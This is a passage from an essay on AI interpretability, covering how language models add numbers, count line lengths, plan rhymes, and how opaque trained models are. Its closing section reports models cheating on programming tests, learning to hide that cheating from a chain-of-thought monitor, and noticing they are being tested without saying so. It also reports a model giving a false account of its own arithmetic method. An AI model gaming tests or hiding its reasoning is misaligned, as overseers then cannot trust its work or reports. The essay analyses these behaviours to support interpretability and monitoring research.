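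To test this, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, but the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. They therefore warned against reading too much into the exact digits.

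The answer 98 does not rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 produces a carry just as 6 + 9 does. The better evidence against carrying is that the estimate of 92 did not change. In the written method that children learn, the tens digit depends on the result in the ones column, whereas the model forms its estimate without first working out the last digit.

The model also uses these features in texts that contain no sum. One citation gives the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, followed by the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for "6 + 9" is active when the model predicts it. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998.

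### How people do the same sum

Most adults know from memory that 6 + 9 is 15. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model has also memorised the table of one-digit sums. People have several methods for two-digit sums and switch between them. To add 36 and 59, some picture the written method. Others split the numbers into tens and ones, or round 59 up to 60, get 96 and take away 1.

| | Written method | Splitting | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
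|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 6 + 9 ends in 5 |
| Tens digit | 3 + 5 + the carried 1 = 9 | 30 + 50 = 80, then 80 + 15 = 95 | The sum is near 92 |
| A slip that gives 85 | Forgetting the carry | Adding 5 to 80 instead of 15 | Estimating the sum at 88 |

All three methods can produce the same wrong answer, so a pattern of errors would be better evidence of which method was used than a single error. People can forget a carry only in sums that require one, and doing so makes the answer too small. A bad estimate could make the answer to any sum too large or too small.

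People also have a sense of roughly how large a number is, which is partly separate from their ability to calculate exactly. In 1991 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with a brain injury who could no longer do simple exact sums but could still reject answers that were far off. In 1999 Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught bilingual volunteers new sums in one of their languages. They later gave exact answers faster in that language than in the other, but gave approximate answers equally fast in both. Exact sums therefore seem to depend on language in a way that estimates do not.

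People also recall small sums and estimate large ones, so the parts of the model's method are less strange than a comparison with the written method suggests. But people normally use an estimate to check an exact answer, whereas the model uses it to get the tens digit. Changing the ones digit partway through the calculation should therefore affect the tens digit differently in people and in the model, which makes this a difference in procedure and not just in how they encode numbers.

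### The model's explanation

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the written method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the sum again within this exchange and found the same features as before, so the request for an explanation had not made the model switch to carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, which usually describe carrying. It learned to do arithmetic as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right, and nothing in that process required its explanations to match its method. People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong too, so psychologists who collect them also time the answers.

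Other models might still use carries. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activity in each of the 32 layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights. By layer 19, the classifiers could identify almost perfectly which columns of a three-digit addition problem produced a carry. But at about the same depth, other classifiers could identify the sum itself, and the carries can be deduced from the sum and the two numbers. The results therefore do not show that the model works out each carry before the next digit, as the written method requires, and Yan does not conclude that it follows the human method.

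*The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses a model's errors as evidence of how it adds. The paper takes a digit that is 1 too low as a sign that the model lost a carry, and a digit that is 1 too high as a sign that it added a carry that was not there. This assumes that the model otherwise adds each column correctly, which the paper checks separately. Even so, a model that estimated the sum and was off by ten would also get the tens digit wrong by 1.

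### An addition module for numbers and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

Llama represents the months as points on a circle, but the researchers found no such circle in layer 18, where the adding happens. The circle appears at the word "August" and then, for the answer, only in layers 22–25. The researchers had reason to expect the model to add on this circle, because August and February are on opposite sides and it could have gone halfway round. The small networks trained on modular addition, described earlier, do work on a circle that fits their task.

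To show what the model was computing at layer 18, researchers isolated the part of that layer's activity that carries the answer and copied it from one question to another. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14 and never named a month. When they copied it from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to output February. Copying from "three months after June" gave 9 and copying from "fifteen months after June" gave 21, although the answer to both questions is September. At this stage the model still has the full total and has not yet reduced it to a number from 1 to 12.

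The model often fails at the later step, converting the total to a month. In 63% of the month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied activity still gave the correct total.

Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 units, about 0.2% of the units in their part of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%. The 28 units also add weekdays and hours.

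These units work with several circles at once. A number's position on each circle is its remainder after division by the size of the circle, and the model adds the remainders separately. For 6 + 8:

| Size of circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 4, 6, 8, … |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, … |
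| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 34, 54, … |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 114, 214, … |

The numbers 4 and 14 are at the same point on the circles of 2, 5 and 10, so telling them apart takes a coarser circle, such as the circle of 20, where they are on opposite sides. No circle in the table separates 14 from 114. This fits an odd result from the copying experiment, where the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14.

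The circle of 100 could identify every sum below 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. On the circle of 2, odd and even numbers are on opposite sides. When the researchers switched off the two units for that circle, the model gave less probability to the right answer and more to the numbers next to it.

Much like Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama combines a rough size with exact information about the last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reported a similar split in 2024, with some parts of a model approximating the size of the sum and others determining, for example, whether it is even.

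### How strong the evidence for circles is

Feucht and colleagues also set the circles to sums they chose. "Four months after March" gives 3 + 4 = 7, or July, so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer to June. The model's answers generally followed such changes, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. They suggest that the circles alone may not fully override what happens in later layers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason.

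A push this strong shows that later layers can use the circles, but it does not show that the circles at their normal strength fully account for the model's answer. The copying experiment is better evidence that the model reuses ordinary addition, because it inserts activity that the model produced itself. Feucht and colleagues examined only one model and did not study how it converts the total to a month.

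Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had found similar structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described each number with nine quantities: a position along a line and two coordinates on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together these form a helix, like a coiled spring. To test this description, they gave GPT-J an addition problem, replaced its internal activity for the first number with activity for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new problem's answer rose. Real activity from the model raised the score by 8.34, activity reconstructed from the helix by 7.21, and activity reconstructed from a curve with nine quantities but no circles by 3.09.

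The helix was a poorer description for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably encode more about numbers than the helix captures. Kantamneni and Tegmark also concluded that the models add with the clock algorithm, by adding angles. Their evidence for this is weaker, because it mostly shows that the answer is represented on circles, which would also be true under the pizza algorithm. Feucht and colleagues' work on single units examines the steps of the calculation more directly. On questions about months, days and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 units read the two inputs separately and multiplied the results, an operation the clock algorithm needs. On ordinary sums, every unit mixed the inputs.

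To add six months to August, Llama follows a plan that people can also use. It turns August into 8, adds 6 and turns 14 back into February. People who recite the months instead take longer to go forward six months than two, whereas Llama does either in one pass through its layers. In the adding step, Llama differs from people in its method as well as in how it encodes numbers. Someone who wrote numbers as points on a circle could still add them by carrying digits, but Llama solves several small remainder problems at once and then finds the number that fits them all.

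### Knowing when a line is full

Many emails, old documents and computer programs have a maximum line length. To predict such text, a model has to determine when the next word won't fit. People can see the margin, but a language model receives a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words represented by numbers, with nothing to show how long each one is.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a limit on line length. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which with a space would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model stays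 on the same line.

The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and compares the total with the length of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. It then checks whether the word it is about to produce will fit. A person would do roughly the same if they had to work from a list of word lengths instead of looking at the page.

The model's encoding of the count resembles the way animal brains represent place and number. It has ten features, each active over a range of positions, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. In mammals, *place cells* fire when the animal is in a particular place, and neighbouring cells cover overlapping places. The model's ranges widen as the count rises, just as brains represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. Other features respond to a certain distance from the end of the line, as *boundary cells* in animals respond to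 a certain distance from a wall.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the encoding by efficiency. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would take up too much room, while placing them all on a straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. A curve that twists through about six dimensions is a good compromise. If brains face the same trade-off, they could develop a similar code, which would support the view that shared constraints produce shared representations.

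The model uses attention heads, which move information between tokens, to compute how much room is left on the line. One head rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for a slightly greater line length, and it responds most strongly when the two match. This head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. The resemblance to place cells and boundary cells does not show whether an animal's brain uses a similar procedure.

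Interventions on the model provide good evidence for this account. Removing the six dimensions hurt the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next, and replacing the count with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also created an illusion with the symbols "@@", which can mark a new starting point for the count in records of changes to computer code. When they inserted these symbols into ordinary text, some heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to the symbols, and the model became much less likely to break the line where it should. People also misjudge lengths when a familiar cue appears in the wrong setting, though Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the illusions work in the same way. They also did not establish how the model settles on a line length when earlier lines differ.

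T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports a partial replication in models that anyone can download. The largest GPT-2 predicted only 19.7% of line breaks correctly, while a Pythia model about a quarter of its size predicted 63.8%, so size alone does not explain the ability. T-Tech suspects that the training data explains the difference. In most of the newer models, a simple formula could recover the position in the line from the internal activity, and the positions formed a smooth curve. This pattern was clearest in layers 3 to 18, never in the first two, where Claude's count was already clear. T-Tech did not alter the activity to test its effect, so its results show that these models encode the count but not whether they use it as Claude does.

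Not every kind of counting produces this code. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied how three open models represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found features resembling place cells when the model could get the quantity from the tokens themselves. When it had to combine information from different positions or work out meaning, the representations were more complicated or had no clear shape. The rotation of the curves was 4–10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B, which suggests that even language models differ from one another in procedure.

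### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhymes were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began a line of verse. They had expected it to write one word at a time and find a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended in the added word 70% of the time.

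The planned word also affected the words before it. The features for "rabbit" helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit. A person who thinks of a rhyme and then writes towards it does the same thing at this level of description. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites research showing that people plan words ahead in ordinary speech too. Of the cases traced here, planning a rhyme is the closest to a shared procedure, although Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the plan.

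*What's the Plan?* also reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Other studies found less. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to prepare for it. One test used short sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" is coming. Among five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights, only the largest did this consistently. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found clear information about the coming rhyme at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested.

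In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the intervention on four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break made the word appear at the start of the next line, instead of the end, in 703 of 720 samples. Jacopin then replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing had been replaced. Jacopin says the results limit the original finding but don't refute it, because the models were far smaller than Claude and the tools cruder.

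Small models can still rhyme. Jacopin got a rhyme rate of 78% by first showing them examples of verse. If the small models really don't plan, then two language models trained in much the same way can both rhyme, one by choosing the last word in advance and the other by choosing it only at the end of the line. In that case, the model that plans rhymes more like a human poet than like the smaller model.

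## Whether different mechanisms make trained models opaque

Researchers have worked out that Llama adds numbers on several circles at once, a method nobody learns at school, so people can understand a mechanism even when it is unfamiliar. The argument's second conclusion, that trained models are opaque, depends on the premise that people understand a system either because they designed it or because they assume it works as they do. People use "opaque" to mean several things with different causes, so we need to separate these meanings before testing that premise.

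### Five kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all its relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if people, given their nature, could never know them all. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, which go through more steps than anyone could check. His standard is very strict, since it makes a pocket calculator opaque to almost everyone who owns one. But it usefully makes opacity depend on the person and the time, so an unchanged system can become less opaque as people learn more about it.

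Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) identifies three causes of opacity: companies keep secrets, most people cannot read code, and machine learning combines so many quantities that its workings do not suit the way people reason. In a spam filter, one of her examples, anyone with access can look up how much a given word counts towards "spam", but the filter adds up a great many such weights to reach a verdict, and no single weight explains it.

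Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes between knowing a program's algorithm as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in one run with particular data on a particular machine. Researchers who have a network's weights can record every number in a run, and the code that multiplies and adds those numbers is fairly short, but they don't know the algorithm that the weights implement. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers "glass box" to "black box" because researchers can see everything inside but don't yet know what it means.

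Five kinds of opacity are worth distinguishing in the argument about brains and machines: secrecy, size, the absence of a design, the use of concepts people lack, and unreliable self-description.

A system can be kept secret or made public whether it was trained or written by hand. A bank can hide a credit formula that an employee wrote, and anyone can download the weights of Llama, a trained model.

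Size matters more, since reading the 8 billion weights of a small Llama model at one per second would take about 250 years. The core of the Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, but programmers can still repair it because its parts have names and stated jobs. Someone who wants to know how Linux saves a file can go to the part that saves files. A model's weights have no such labels, which makes its size a much worse problem.

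Outcome optimisation produces that kind of system. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes an example. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip until they could tell a high tone from a low one. A few cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held their values constant. The circuit was small and did not resemble a brain, but it was puzzling because nobody had decided what any of the cells was for.

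People who build language models describe them in similar terms. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic says it is unclear how a trained model works because its makers only gave it tasks and had it improve at them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". He calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That seems too strong. People took aspirin for seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, though aspirin does far fewer things than a language model.

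A model may also use concepts people lack. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a model that monitors a physical system and tracks its entropy. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics could look at when that part of the model was active and find no pattern. Other concepts a model uses might be unknown to anyone. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a model could consist of neat basic variables, some of which don't correspond to anything people can interpret.

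A model can be opaque in this way even if its mechanism resembles the brain's, because people don't have concepts for most of what their own brains do. In 2005 researchers in Norway found that certain cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is at regularly spaced points, which form a grid of triangles across the floor. Humans seem to have similar cells, but nobody had ever noticed them by introspection. Unfamiliar concepts are still more likely in a mechanism unlike the brain's.

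People can misdescribe how they reached a result, as can models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reported carrying the 1 in a sum when it had not. *Telling more than we can know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position as a reason. Reports can also be incomplete without being false. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study from Anthropic, found that Claude can report on a small set of its representations, while much more processing happens automatically.

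| Kind of opacity | Does outcome optimisation cause it? | Does it need a mechanism unlike the brain's? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | No | No |
| Sheer size | Not by itself, though it lets engineers build huge systems without planning the parts | No |
| Absence of a design | Yes | No |
| Concepts people lack | It allows them, because it rewards any concept that improves the score | No, but a difference makes them more likely |
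| Unreliable self-description | Yes, unless the training also checks the descriptions | No |

The argument therefore takes more steps than it needs to reach its second conclusion. Premise 1, that training selects systems by their results, already explains why models come without a design and why their explanations of themselves can be wrong. Both problems would remain even if training happened to find the brain's mechanism. If a difference in mechanism makes models more opaque, it must do so mainly by introducing unfamiliar concepts or by removing a way people could otherwise have understood the models.

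### Whether a copied brain would be easier to understand

Knowing that a system works like a brain does not explain how it works. If engineers scanned a woman's brain and ran an exact copy of it on a computer, nobody could explain how the copy recognised a face or understood a sentence, because neuroscientists cannot yet explain how the original does. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* also compares language models to the brain when it introduces the problem they pose, and notes that neuroscientists are nowhere near a full explanation of the brain.

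The copy would at least be easier to study than the original. The computer scientist David Bau says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can spend five years looking at a handful of neurons, whereas researchers can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes. The difficulty is making sense of so much data. Trained models are easier to inspect because they run on computers, whether or not they resemble brains.

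People could, however, predict what the copy would do. If someone told it that its sister was in hospital, almost anyone would expect it to ask which hospital and what had happened. They could predict this without neuroscience, by imagining hearing the same news themselves. Premise 5 has some force because this method would not help them with a system whose mechanism was very different.

A careful defence of the premise is that a thought's effects depend on the rest of the mind it belongs to. When a friend thinks "I promised", we know roughly what will follow, such as reluctance to cancel and guilt about forgetting, because the same thought is connected to similar things in us. If we found a part of a machine that is active whenever someone makes a promise, we could accurately label it "promise" and still not know what the machine will do next, because we don't know what that part is connected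 to or how those other parts respond to it.

A further part of the defence is that, although we can learn a lot about an unfamiliar system by watching it, what we learn may hold only in the situations we have watched. We can guess how our friends would behave in a shipwreck, though we have probably never seen them in one, because we can imagine ourselves in the same situation. With an alien system, we would have only its past behaviour to go on, which might be a poor guide to what it does in a new situation. It would also be hard to work out the alien parts of the system explicitly, since people find it hard enough to explain the parts of their own minds.

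This is a good argument about prediction, but it overstates how reliable imagination is. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram described an experiment to a group of students, in which an experimenter would tell volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this. The students predicted that about 1% would continue to the highest level. In the experiment, 26 of 40 did. The students had the same kind of brain as the volunteers, but still badly mispredicted how they would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

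People can also predict some of what a system will do without sharing its mental structure. A strong chess program will almost certainly beat an amateur, whatever goes on inside it, and a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. The mechanism matters less in such cases because the goal or the rules limit what the system can do. Language models learned from human writing, so someone who imagines what a person would write next can often predict a model's answer, though not how the model reached it.

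A different mechanism therefore removes a shortcut for predicting a model's behavior, one that works best in ordinary human situations. Similarity to humans would never have explained the model, so we don't lose an explanation when the mechanism differs.

### Strange methods and familiar concepts

An unfamiliar mechanism can also be simple. Someone who has only ever added numbers one by one may be surprised by the formula for the sum of 1 to 100, but can learn it in a minute. Engineers understand planes even though planes don't flap their wings. The circles in Llama are a strange way to add, but mathematicians have worked with remainders for centuries, so the researchers already had the ideas they needed. How hard a mechanism is to understand depends on how many parts it has, how they interact and whether people have concepts that fit them, rather than on how much it resembles the brain.

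Human concepts are more likely to fit models' representations where those representations converge. Vision and language models both group cars together, for example, so "car" is a reasonable name for that group in each. But they arrange the individual cars within the group differently, so a researcher may correctly identify a model's representation of cars and still not know which cars it represents as similar.

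*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about future systems more capable than people, predicts that these systems' concepts will match human ones more closely in some subjects than in others. For everyday visible things, such as tables and dogs, there may be no better way to identify them than by the features people use. A weak system might classify dogs by some confused pattern, but a stronger one would move closer to the human concept, and there would be little reason for an even stronger one to move away again.

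Theoretical concepts are different, because people keep replacing them. Physicists have dropped nearly all of the ancient Greeks' concepts of matter and motion, but the concept of a dog has hardly changed. A system better at physics than any person might therefore use ideas no physicist has had. The essay compares the people overseeing such a system to people in the year 500 trying to understand a modern physicist's electronics. Specialised concepts could also be unfamiliar. Nobody would think of pieces of wood as pawns before chess was invented, and a system might invent many such concepts for tasks people have never thought about.

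The essay gives two reasons why models might use human concepts anyway. The world may contain natural divisions that almost any learner will find, or learning a human language may bring that language's concepts with it. The second reason applies especially well to language models, but probably not to every part of them, because a model can use a human word correctly and still compute something people have no word for.

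### How readable single neurons are

Whether human concepts fit a trained model is partly an empirical question, and the evidence about individual units, which researchers usually call neurons, changed in 2026.

For years, most interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons made little sense. In the standard example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to the leading explanation, *superposition*, a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. Researchers therefore trained second networks to separate the concepts into features, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes two problems with this approach. Different teams produced different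 maps of the same model, and a feature that supposedly meant "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the early evidence. He now thinks the cats and cars that activate one neuron in InceptionV1 share a V-shaped outline. The explanation also fits new cases, which matters because any two things have something in common. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it.

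Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures arise because neurons start responding to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find the combination baffling.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. Both networks came from outcome optimisation, and the difference in readability came from design changes that engineers had made for other reasons.

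Cammarata gives rough figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a *pole*. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and how weak a response must be before researchers ignore it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

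In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the 1.7% and the later 90% are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model both times. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The model had not changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture.

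A stricter approach is to test whether a description of a neuron predicts what it does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The test was easier than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, which seldom resembles what a neuron responds to.

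Tigges and colleagues also ran two harder tests. In the first, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with activity simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. In the second, they used descriptions to write new text that made neurons more active than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which someone who had misunderstood the neurons would be unlikely to manage. However, they acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

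*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, examines how neurons affect a model's output as well as what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of a gospel. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, even though the inputs seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also found that although facts are spread over many neurons, those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

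These results suggest that people can understand a model's parts even though nobody designed them. They also show that human concepts fit much of what is inside a language model. But knowing what each part means does not yet explain how the parts work together to produce the model's behavior.

### From readable parts to a complete explanation

Nanda argues in Hindustan Times that a neuron that detects pointed objects looks harmless but might do something quite different in combination with a neuron that detects socks. To rule that out, researchers would have to understand the combinations of neurons, which vastly outnumber the neurons themselves.

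Small gaps in understanding also add up. Suppose researchers understand 97% of a model's neurons, and a behaviour depends on 100 of them. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that they understand all 100 is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. They might still get a good idea of the behaviour from the neurons they do understand, but they couldn't guarantee that nothing unexpected is going on.

When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the main part of the network each time it ran, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Researchers could therefore make the task easier by starting with the strongest activity and ignoring most of the rest. But the loss is an average over a great deal of text, so a rare but important behaviour would hardly affect it.

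Some of the main research groups no longer have complete explanation as their immediate goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model did something its makers did not want.

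This is compatible with the encouraging results on neurons. Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency, and a team can stop pursuing a complete explanation because it has more pressing work. Partial understanding can already be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

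Another approach translates a model's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the model they were studying. The first described a pattern of activity in words, the second tried to reconstruct the pattern from that description alone, and training rewarded both for an accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not said so in its output. The researchers checked such findings with other methods.

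If a description in ordinary English is enough to reconstruct much of a model's activity, human concepts must fit that activity fairly well. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The first copy, which writes the descriptions, is itself a language model, so it can include a plausible but false detail, and training will not remove that detail if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. The method is itself trained by optimising for an outcome, so its users have to ask the same questions about it as about the original model.

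### When models reason in writing

Many current models write out a line of reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People can read this reasoning, which may make the models less opaque, but how far they can trust it depends on what training rewards.

Suppose a model has to fix a faulty program, and its reward is 1 if the program then passes a set of tests. It could repair the fault, or it could cheat by making the program recognise the tests and return the expected answers. Compare three attempts that all pass:

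| Attempt | Reward for passing the tests | Reward if suspicious reasoning costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault and describes the repair | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

Training of this kind makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if its reward is below average. When the reward depends only on the tests, all three attempts receive the same reward, so training does not favor concealed cheating over open cheating, or honesty over either. With the penalty, the average reward is 0.83, and only the attempt that openly describes the cheating falls below it. The model then learns to stop writing down plans to cheat, without necessarily learning to stop cheating.

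In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues describe a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote openly that it was doing so. When they penalised the reasoning that a monitor had flagged, the model eventually learned to cheat without revealing its intention.

For this reason, Pachocki writes, OpenAI has tried to reward the results of a model's reasoning without supervising the reasoning. Training then gives the model no *direct* incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought. OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable, and this helped keep the model readable to the company.

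Nobody knows in advance how a model will work because training rewards only results, but rewarding only results can also remove one reason for the model's reasoning to become misleading. Models reason in readable language because they first learn from human text, and training on results does not necessarily make their reasoning unreadable.

However, removing an incentive to hide things does not create an incentive to write everything down. If a model can do a step internally, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds 36 and 59, it can get its reward without mentioning the step. Pachocki notes that a model may also have unwanted tendencies that don't depend on written reasoning and so need not appear in it. Indirect incentives to hide things may also remain, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and training that makes the answers more agreeable could affect the reasoning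 too. A chain of thought can therefore provide good evidence of a problem, but it is less reliable for ruling one out.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on these records less and less, and gives three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and with the use of software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, so it can no longer keep the reasoning clearly separate from what it rewards or penalises. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, they can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

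Lindsey reports the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both companies would benefit from reliable written reasoning, but they report that it is becoming less reliable.

Pachocki argues more broadly that because AI results from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, people cannot assume it will apply what it has learned to new situations as a person would. This claim is more cautious than premise 4, which says that the mechanisms probably differ, and it leaves open whether an unfamiliar mechanism also means unfamiliar motives. But it explains why he wants to observe how models reason instead of guessing by analogy with people.

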